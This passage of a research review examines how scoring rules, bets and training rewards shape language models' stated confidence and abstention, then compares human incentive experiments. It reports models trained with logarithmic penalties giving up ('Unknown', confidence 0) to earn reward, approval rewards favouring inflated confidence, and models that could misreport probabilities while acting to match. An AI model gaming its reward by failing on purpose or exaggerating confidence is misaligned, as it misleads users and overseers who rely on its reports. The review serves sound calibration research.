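This is compatible with the penalty results, because Kumaran and colleagues examined which questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues examined whether it declines more of them as the penalty for mistakes rises. A model with a fixed cutoff of 77% would use its confidence on every question but ignore the size of the penalty. Its decisions would be nearly ideal at $L = 3$, but it would be too cautious at $L = 0.1$ and far too willing to answer at $L = 100$.

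In the last part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, which a fixed cutoff can't explain. Differences in design probably account for much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the researchers varied | How the model could decline | Effect on abstention |
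|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstain instead of answering | Almost none |
| Moon | Threshold in a scoring rule | Implied by the rule, or named in an extra line | None, or a slight fall |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Threshold, with instructions to rate confidence and compare the two | Pick a fifth numbered option | Clear rise |

Kumaran and colleagues instructed the model to rate its confidence silently, compare it with the threshold, and then give either its answer or the number 5, which meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help. The model did not have to work out the threshold from a penalty, and asking for help may be an easier choice than giving up.

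With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Their results show that models can follow a threshold with a suitable prompt, but don't establish that they usually do.

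Even with detailed instructions, the decisions were far from the rule. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Model size may also matter, since Moon's main models were small, but Wang and colleagues found little response in larger ones. Moon reports that four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' test. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had never answered.

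The causal evidence comes from changing Gemma's internal activity. The researchers identified a pattern that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence. However, the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent the inclination to abstain, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

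In a separate step, the models also rated their confidence in their first answers using ten verbal categories. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although the ratings were worse at identifying correct answers.

### Bets of different sizes

The size of a bet can reveal how confident a system is, while a choice to accept or decline shows only whether its estimate is above or below a threshold. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, three models bet an invented currency on whether six other models, not they themselves, had answered mathematics and logic questions correctly. Each bettor started with a million coins and could stake up to 100,000 on one judgment.

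Accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the four rounds, accuracy rose from 75% to 87% with betting and from 79% to 82% without it, but part of the larger gain with betting came from its lower start. The table gives the accuracy at each size of stake.

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
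| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The budget helps explain why stakes varied at all. Each round required 150 bets, and their total couldn't exceed the bettor's balance, so in the first round a bettor could place at most ten of the largest bets. A bettor who cared only about average winnings would save those for the judgments most likely to be right. A model asked for a probability has no such limit and can answer 95% every time.

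The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 3% of the bets were that large. Balances also grew from one million coins to an average of 6.7 million, which made large bets easier to make in later rounds, when accuracy was also higher. One of the models being judged answered 97 of the 100 questions correctly, and two others each answered 95, so betting heavily on those three would have paid off without any insight into particular questions.

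Predicting success every time for the four strongest models and failure every time for the two weakest would have been right 86% of the time, which beats the bettors. The bettors had only short descriptions of the models at first and had to learn their strengths from the results of each round. Still, the size of a bet may have reflected how strong the model was overall more than how likely it was to be right on that question. To test this, researchers could compare large and small bets on the same model.

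### What decisions reveal that the number leaves out

Stated probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still omit information the system uses to decide which tasks to accept. Suppose the coding agent gives itself a 60% chance of fixing each of 20 bugs, then accepts ten and declines ten. The programmer has it attempt all 20 anyway, and it fixes eight of the ten it accepted and four of the ten it declined. It fixes 12 of 20 overall, so the 60% is right on average, but its decisions reflect differences in difficulty that its estimates leave out.

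Yamin and colleagues looked for this pattern in the medical cases they also used to test a scoring-rule prompt. In one conversation a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. If the probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision shouldn't help to predict who is ill. In symbols, the decision $a$ and the true condition $\theta$ should be independent given the stated probability $p$:

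$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

This test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

All 16 combinations of model and medical condition failed the test. To measure how much information was missing from the stated probability, the researchers predicted who was ill, first using that probability alone and then using it together with the decision.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the decision | 95% interval |
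|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The probabilities that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 stated captured most of the information in their decisions, while Llama's left out considerably more. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't make any of the combinations pass, as expected if the probabilities are missing information rather than uniformly too high or low.

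Random variation may explain some of the missing information, since the stated probabilities varied by around 10 points between repeats. A decision from a separate conversation could then improve predictions by adding a second noisy measure of the same judgment. Replacing the decision with a second stated probability would test this. If predictions improved just as much, the models wouldn't necessarily have information beyond what their stated probabilities reflect.

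Yamin and colleagues' second test checks whether choices shift toward the actions that are better if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the data were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never shifted the wrong way. The remaining combination, Llama on the fever cases, failed the test.

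Passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational decision maker who believed the model's stated probability could have made the same choices. It wouldn't prove that the model believes that probability, because a system that deliberately misreported its probability and chose its actions to match could also pass.

### When a bet is the better measure

A bet is more useful than a stated number when the number hardly varies but the decisions do. If the coding agent rates every bug at 95% but accepts only half of them, its choices may show which ones it can fix. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a game that measures confidence without asking for a number. A model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the number they get right together. The model should answer when it is more likely to be right than the teammate, so the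 teammate's accuracy sets the threshold.

Most of the models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly before never exceeded 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Some models also leaned one way overall, with Grok-3 passing too many questions to a teammate and GPT-4.1 too few. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate and could skip questions instead. A decision depends on both confidence and willingness to act, so a model that declines often may be unsure or merely cautious.

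Varying the stakes could in principle separate the two. If the agent accepts the login bug when $L = 1$ and declines it when $L = 3$, its implied chance of success is between 50% and 75%, and testing penalties in between would narrow the range. This works only if the agent adjusts to the penalty. The method would reveal very little about models like those in Wang and colleagues' and Moon's experiments, which behaved almost the same at every penalty or threshold.

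Asking for betting odds instead can introduce a new error. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked older models for fair odds on their answers to questions about cause and effect. In 55% of cases, GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1, which imply a 50% chance of being right, although 67% of its answers were right. With a shorter question, it gave 1:1 odds in 81% of cases, apparently because it misunderstood the request.

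Who can see the bet also matters, because an agent can use a visible bet to bluff. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters opened with about the same bets in public as in private, but a programmer who assigns work to whichever agent bets most gives every agent a reason to bet more.

The best evidence of whether the agent will start a risky database migration without asking is what it does when given the choice. For deciding whether it should start, an estimate corrected against past results is usually more useful, because the programmer can set the threshold according to how bad a failure would be. Moon tested this approach by calculating each model's probability of being correct from its token probabilities, then correcting it with graded answers. With a 50% threshold, the corrected probability led to answers on 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models made their own decisions,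 with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, they answered only 7% of questions, got 82% of those right, and earned a lower score overall.

The correction didn't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than never answering. A correction fitted on a log of small bug fixes may be just as misleading for a database migration.

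## What happens when the reward is applied in training

A scoring rule in a prompt can influence a model only through the words that describe it, but a rule applied in training can change the model's behavior even if the model never sees it. The model produces several replies to the same task, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Stated probabilities that receive more reward become more common, whether or not the model represents the reward internally. The change lasts after training, even when the prompt doesn't mention a reward.

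A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the login bug and succeeds twice. It states 90% for one success and one failure, and 60% for the other success and the other failure. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group average.

| Attempt | Reward for success alone | Success minus squared error |
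|---|---|---|
| Success, stated 90% | +0.50 | +0.83 |
| Success, stated 60% | +0.50 | +0.68 |
| Failure, stated 90% | −0.50 | −0.98 |
| Failure, stated 60% | −0.50 | −0.53 |

In the last column, the two attempts where the agent stated 90% add up to −0.15, and the two where it stated 60% add up to +0.15. The update therefore moves the agent toward stating 60%, which is closer to its actual success rate of 50%. When the reward depends only on success, both pairs add up to zero and the update favours neither number. In practice, one number will often coincide with more successes by chance, so the stated probability can still drift.

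*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO can compare only the numbers the agent states. If the agent had stated 90% all four times, the comparison could not have favoured 60%. Some models vary their answers very little. When Lovén and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for its confidence, 93% of the replies they selected gave 100% and the rest gave 95%.

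### Rewarding correctness alone

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading is why models keep making confident false statements. They compare models to students who guess at hard exam questions because guessing improves their scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Because developers compete on such benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

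This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state high probabilities, since a reward for success alone doesn't depend on the stated probability. Researchers have to measure stated probabilities before and after correctness-only training to see how the training affects them.

### Training with and without a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available model. They trained one copy for correctness alone and another with their combined reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The second copy wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, so it estimated its chance of success after answering.

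The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so that many questions were hard to answer from the text provided. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

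| Model | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: correct | Unfamiliar sets: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but probably only because the model got more answers right. After training, it got 37% of the questions wrong, and its Brier score was also 0.37. A model with that error rate that always reported 100% confidence would get exactly these scores, so the trained model's confidence had probably settled near 100%.

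On the unfamiliar sets, accuracy hardly changed but the calibration error rose. The untrained model's average confidence there can't have been above about 93%, so correctness-only training probably added several points to estimates that were already far too high. This copy of the model didn't state any confidence until the researchers asked for it at the test, so the increase must be a side effect of learning to answer.

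With the combined reward, the model lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and became almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but most of that improvement didn't require knowing which answers were right, since stating 62% for every question would have lowered the score to about 0.24. The rest came from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The correctness-only model's token probabilities did this slightly better than the combined-reward model, with an AUROC of 0.72, although they were badly calibrated.

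Results on the unfamiliar sets are better evidence that the model learned something general. AUROC there rose from 0.50 to 0.68, and a constant estimate can't raise AUROC. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were correct did nearly as well on HotpotQA but reached only 0.58 on the unfamiliar sets. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can draw on the internal representations it used to produce them. The first model's calibration error was still large at 0.21, as they acknowledge.

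Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave weaker results. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness-only training, at almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the combined reward gave an AUROC of 0.60 and an accuracy of 50.9%, compared with 52.5% accuracy for correctness-only training. A version first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets dropped to 43.8%.

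Damani and colleagues also tested the reward and the instruction to analyse uncertainty separately. Giving the same instruction to the model trained only for correctness reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. The training reward therefore reduced calibration error far more than the prompt did, though the prompt asked for an analysis and didn't promise a reward.

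The combined reward also made confidence more coherent. When a question has one right answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions, they often exceeded 100%, but by less than the totals from the model rewarded only for correctness.

### ConfTuner and behavioural calibration

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained only the confidence and used no reinforcement learning. A model that is about to state a percentage assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is its probability of stating $i$%, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

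$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

ConfTuner's penalty is the average squared error over every confidence number the model might have stated. GRPO estimates a similar average from a few samples, so it can miss numbers that the model rarely states. ConfTuner includes them all, although a number with almost no probability has little influence on the update. The penalty applies after the model has answered, so the model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrong.

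Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets. The table gives the calibration error, with the results for those four averaged.

| Model | HotpotQA: before | HotpotQA: after | Unfamiliar sets: before | Unfamiliar sets: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

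The same method made Llama well calibrated on HotpotQA but left Qwen with a very large error. Training may therefore not produce honest reports, even when honesty provably minimises the penalty. Li and colleagues also found that discrimination improved, including when models trained on percentages had to answer "high", "medium" or "low". This is some evidence that the models learned more than which digits to write.

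Behavioural calibration aims to make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the user. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first tried the most direct approach. For each mathematics problem, the researchers drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt along with the scoring rule, and applied the same rule in training. A right answer earned 1, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $t/(1-t)$.

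Training applied the reward described in the prompt, but the model didn't learn to use the description. It declined to answer about equally often at every stated threshold, and too often when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. They call the experiments preliminary, and the results cover only 60 training steps.

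The large penalties may be part of the problem. At a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold would therefore score best by declining to answer unless it is certain.

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence and a program compared it with the threshold. One of the rewards they used for this was the same as Damani and colleagues' combined reward. They trained models with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the models could decline questions rather than answer them all. On a hard mathematics test, the gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. With natural logarithms, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.2 for the trained models and 1.2 for GPT-5.

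Each gain is relative to that model's own starting point, so this doesn't mean the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that is nearly always wrong can get a low calibration error by stating low probabilities throughout, so this result isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge.

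### Giving up to be right about failing

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to give up on questions when they earn more by failing and predicting the failure than by trying. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards and measured how many questions it answered correctly. Of the four rewards in the table, only the one with a doubled Brier penalty and the one with a logarithmic penalty ever favor giving up, which they do on hard questions.

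| Questions | Success alone | Success minus Brier | Success minus twice Brier | Success minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
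| HotpotQA with all sources | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On HotpotQA with sources removed, the doubled Brier and logarithmic penalties both cut accuracy by the largest proportion on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. With the logarithmic penalty, the model lost about two-thirds of its correct answers on easy questions and nine-tenths on hard ones. Some replies at the end of training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such replies received more reward than honest attempts at hard questions, so training made them more common, which needn't involve any intention to fail.

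The theory predicts the mathematics results less well. With the doubled Brier penalty, an ideal agent gives up only on questions where its chance of being right is below 50%. Under this penalty, the model kept trying the hard BigMath questions, though it got only 32% of them right when trained for success alone. It gave up on all the DeepMath questions, including any it could have answered reliably. One possible reason is that every update changes parameters the model uses for all questions, so giving up on hard ones can spread to easy ones. BigMath's easy questions, which the model got right about 95% of the time, may have kept it from learning to give up.

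Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure with the rewards that rule it out in theory. They describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to accuracy when training for success alone, but one of the rewards cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%. That reward gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence.

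A weak incentive to improve could explain that drop. Under this reward, raising a 5% chance of success to 10% adds about 0.004 to an honest agent's expected reward, about half what it adds under the combined reward with a single Brier penalty. The drop could also come from one unstable training run. A model can still end up less accurate after training with a reward under which it never gains by failing.

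The choice of reward also affected the direction of the remaining errors. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident. Rewards that penalise overestimates more heavily generally produced lower estimates, although one model, which often broke the required format on DeepMath, didn't fit this pattern.

### Selecting answers that win approval

Lovén and colleagues tested an approval reward without training a model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming, and sampled up to 32 answers to each. A program with access to the correct answers scored each sample, subtracting a Brier penalty and adding a bonus if the confidence reached a threshold. It kept the answer with the highest score. The researchers varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed across 540 configurations.

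Lovén and colleagues calculated confidence in this experiment from the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, because the model's stated numbers barely varied. The resulting measure is not an estimate of the probability of success.

Without a bonus, selecting the best of 32 answers cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. When the bonus had four times the weight of accuracy, the score was about 0.39. Confidence also clustered just above the threshold. For tasks where the model's success rate was below a threshold of 70%, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer to choose from or selected at random. The main results held for two other models.

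These results follow almost directly from the scoring formula. A program that searches for answers above a threshold will find them if the samples vary enough, and the preference for those answers is built into the program, not the model. The experiment shows that the model's samples varied enough for selection to make a large difference. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training with the same reward would teach a model to exaggerate.

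The paper also warns about its effect sizes, which range from 1.10 to 5.35 standard deviations. Two of the tests treat answers as independent, although the same answers recur across configurations. The largest effect, the difference in inflation between hard and easy tasks, is exaggerated because it comes from comparing individual answers instead of tasks. This effect was even larger, at 6.47, when the program chose at random, so it reflects the model's usual overconfidence on hard tasks and not the bonus.

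Training might not teach the agent to exaggerate, even when exaggerating would raise its reward. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of fixing the login bug, approval requires a report of at least 75%, and approval adds 0.20 to the reward. Raising the report to 65% lowers the reward by 0.0025 on average and doesn't win approval, so small exaggerations are discouraged. The reward rises only if the report reaches 75%, and the agent has to state such a number occasionally for training to reinforce it. Since most models already overestimate their chances, many would probably do so often enough.

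### From questions to long tasks

In question answering, each confidence statement can be checked quickly. An agent working on a long task may state its confidence dozens of times before anyone knows whether it succeeded. These estimates can also be very inaccurate. On the long research tasks in *Last Step Matters*, agents' confidence averaged 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of attempts succeeded.

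Hathidara adapted the calibration reward to multi-step tasks by scoring the agent's confidence at every step against the final result. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each household task six times in a text simulation. Hathidara compared four versions of the calibration reward with a control that rewarded only success and correct formatting.

| Measure | Before training | Control | Four calibration rewards |
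|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC among attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from stating lower probabilities. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and stating 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better). The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, they scored between 0.137 and 0.157, again only a little better than the 0.161 they would have scored by stating the success rate each time.

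Two of the four rewards included a small bonus for reporting probabilities near 50%, meant to keep confidence away from 0% and 100%. With this bonus, an honest report gets slightly less reward than one shifted toward 50%. Under the single Brier reward, for example, an agent with a 5.7% chance of success gets the most reward by reporting about 18%. That may account for much of the 0.115 calibration error that remained in that version, since the reward favoured an overestimate.

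The agents got better at recognising hard tasks. Before training, their confidence at the first step barely predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.56. After training, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.70. But they didn't get measurably better at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, which was the main test Hathidara had set in advance.

The way GRPO groups attempts may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the calibration reward favours lower confidence at every step, including the first. The agent learns that this kind of task usually fails, but the group contains no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

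In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the agent did learn to recognise better attempts early in a game. AUROC among attempts at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not improve over the whole game. The agent's success rate also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%. A larger agent with 14 billion parameters improved less on the household tasks, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73. A live test on a simulated shopping site had too few successes to judge.

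Each of these live experiments with the smaller household agent used a single training run, and results can depend heavily on the training method. When Hathidara trained on recorded shopping sessions, six different calibration rewards gave similar AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.88. One was a linear penalty, which should push reports to 0% or 100%, but AUROC doesn't measure how extreme the reports are. Changing how the algorithm compared replies had a larger effect. With one reward held fixed, GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while a similar algorithm that compares each reply with the average of the others reached 0.80 and 0.88.

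If the results carry over from small agents in text simulations to coding, a programmer could use the confidence reported by an agent trained this way to decide which bugs to delegate. The programmer would have much less reason to rely on it when deciding whether to stop a run that has started to go wrong.

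## How people's estimates respond to incentives, and how AI systems compare

Paying people for accurate confidence often makes them more confident without making them right more often. It sometimes helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones, though less reliably. Rewards can also change how hard or how fast people work, so the most useful experiments separate effects on stated confidence from effects on performance.

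### Stakes revealed after the answer

Maël Lebreton and colleagues tested how incentives affect people's stated confidence in four experiments published in 2018. In the first, 24 people briefly saw two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. They learned what was at stake only after choosing. It was a chance to win €1, a chance to lose €1, or nothing. They then stated their confidence in their choice, from 50% to 100%. The stake came too late to affect the choice, so it could change overconfidence only by changing their stated confidence.

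To reward honest answers, the researchers used a lottery rule that economists call matching probability. A computer draws a random number. If the number is below the person's stated confidence, the person gets the prize if their answer was right. If it is above, the person gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. Someone who is 60% sure but states 80% gives up tickets with chances between 60% and 80%, which are all more likely to win than their answer.

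Suppose the person has a chance $p$ of being right and states $c$, and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of getting the prize is

$$cp + \frac{1-c^2}{2} = \frac{1+p^2}{2} - \frac{(c-p)^2}{2}$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning the prize, as with the Brier score. The lottery rule also works for people who dislike risk, because there is only one prize and anyone who wants it should want the best chance of getting it.

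Confidence rose by about 2 points when people could win €1 and fell by about 2 points when they could lose it (2.06 points per step, with a standard error of 0.42). An honest report was best in both cases, so the shift did not help them earn more. People were already overconfident, so the chance of a gain made their calibration worse and the chance of a loss made it better.

Discrimination also improved when money was at stake, whether as a possible gain or loss. A signal detection measure of it rose by 0.34, nearly four times the standard error.

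In the second experiment, 21 new people did the task under the lottery rule, which is an accuracy reward, and under a success reward, which paid for right answers. Confidence shifted by similar amounts under the two schemes, 2.5 and 1.9 points per step respectively. Discrimination improved by 0.40 with the accuracy reward but by only 0.04 with the success reward, which was well within the margin of error. Paying for right answers therefore biased people's confidence without making it more informative.

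The last two experiments used stakes from 10 cents up to €1 or €2. Larger stakes shifted confidence further but didn't detectably improve discrimination. Neither included trials without money, so they couldn't test whether any stake was better than none.

The researchers suggest that people mistake their pleasant or unpleasant feelings about the money for evidence about their answer. If people were persuading themselves that they were right because they wanted to be, they should have been more confident when they could lose money, since they would want to avoid the loss, but their confidence fell.

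The bias barely lowered people's chance of winning the prize. An otherwise honest person who overstated their confidence by 2 points lowered their chance by only 0.04 percentage points, even though the random numbers in these experiments ranged from 50% to 100%, which doubles the penalty in the formula. The results show that small sums can shift confidence, but they don't show that people would keep the bias if it lowered their chance of winning much more.

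### Judging someone else's choice

Later experiments tested how much the effect depends on people judging their own work. In *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people clouds of moving dots. Half decided which way the dots were moving, and the other half watched a computer decide. Everyone then rated the chance that the decision was right, with £1 to win, £1 to lose or nothing at stake.

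Possible gains or losses shifted confidence in both groups, but less among those judging the computer. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports four further experiments in which incentives also biased people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about outside facts. The paper attributes this to incentives changing how much weight people give to evidence for the option they favour.

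Asking a second person to judge the work should therefore reduce this bias, but may not remove it if that person has the same money at stake. A manager whose bonus depends on a bug fix could be too confident in a patch that someone else wrote.

The effect can also be small. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, 2022) repeated the contrast task with 32 people in a brain scanner, but rewarded correct choices instead of accurate confidence. Confidence shifted by 0.8 points per step, less than half as much as in the first 2018 experiment. Discrimination didn't improve, which agrees with the earlier result for success rewards.

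The researchers had expected one region at the front of the brain to represent both the money and people's confidence, which might explain why the two interact, but their first analysis didn't support this. The region's confidence signal was strong when people could win money but weaker when nothing was at stake or they could lose. This pattern ties the effect to how the human brain handles rewards, so there is no particular reason to expect a language model to share the effect, unless it learns it by imitating what people write.

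### Paying for predictions of memory

People in those experiments judged answers they had already given. Accurate predictions are harder to reward because people can change what they do to make a prediction come true. In a memory test, someone could study only six words, predict a 100% chance of recalling each of them and 0% for the rest, and get every prediction right.

Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk*, tried to prevent this by paying for recall as well. In two experiments with 128 and 129 people, each person studied 60 German nouns and predicted the chance of recalling each one. Everyone earned 5 cents for the first word they recalled, 6 more for the second, 7 more for the third and so on. Half could also win or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction.

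Someone who rated a word at 0% gains 10 cents by holding it back, because the prediction payment changes from a loss of 5 cents to a gain of 5. But someone who recalls 20 words gives up 24 cents of the success reward by leaving one out. Deliberate forgetting therefore pays only for people who recall fewer than six words, and most recalled over 20. The success reward discourages people from failing on purpose to make their predictions accurate, as it does for models in Damani and colleagues' training reward.

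| | Experiment 1: paid for recall | Experiment 1: also paid for predictions | Experiment 2: paid for recall | Experiment 2: also paid for predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 38% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Overconfidence | about 0 | 14 points | 1 point | 9 points |
| Discrimination (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Recall was about the same in both groups, at 36% to 39% in the first experiment and 43% to 44% in the second. Paying for accurate predictions thus made well-calibrated people overconfident. Discrimination, measured here by a rank correlation, improved significantly only in the first experiment. Even that gain could have come from people choosing which words to learn, because the payment for recall depended only on how many words they remembered.

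The evidence for overconfidence is also less certain in the second experiment. The two groups' average predictions did not differ significantly (p = 0.22) in a more detailed analysis that included features of each word, such as how easy it was to picture.

The payment for predictions was linear, and linear rules favour predictions of 0% or 100%. Someone with a 40% chance of recalling a word would have earned the most on average by predicting 0%. People paid only for recall predicted about 40% on average, so trying to maximise earnings would probably have lowered many predictions. The average rose instead, so, as in the 2018 experiments, the payoff doesn't explain the direction of the change. Bröder and colleagues suggest that the prospect of winning money put people in a more optimistic mood. Their instructions may have encouraged this by stressing that people could earn up to €3 extra and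 couldn't lose much on any word.

Some earlier studies seem to show the opposite. According to Bröder and colleagues, two studies that rewarded students for judging their exam results accurately found less overconfidence. But the students' calibration improved because they did better in the exams, not because they lowered their estimates. Two memory studies found that people made lower or better-calibrated predictions when they were paid, but neither study prevented them from adjusting what they recalled.

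Larger payments don't seem to eliminate people's errors. Bröder and colleagues describe a study by Benjamin Enke and colleagues that offered people in Kenya roughly a month's income for avoiding well-known reasoning errors. The participants took longer over the problems but were only slightly more accurate. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that even when large rewards were at stake, sports fans were much more likely than neutral observers to predict that the fans' team would win. The fans' answers to follow-up questions suggested that many believed their predictions.

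### Rewards for finishing early

A reward for finishing a task quickly is a success reward, because it depends on the work and not on the forecast. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald tested one in 1997, using word puzzles similar to anagrams. *Hidden inefficiency* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2022) describes the payments. People could earn $2 for finishing a minute faster than in a practice round and $4 for two minutes faster. They could earn $2 for forecasting their time to within a minute and $4 for forecasting it to within 30 seconds.

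People paid only for speed underestimated how long they would take, and people paid only for accuracy overestimated it. Those paid for both had the smallest error. The speed group also worked the fastest, so some of their optimism was justified, but their forecasts were too short even for that faster pace.

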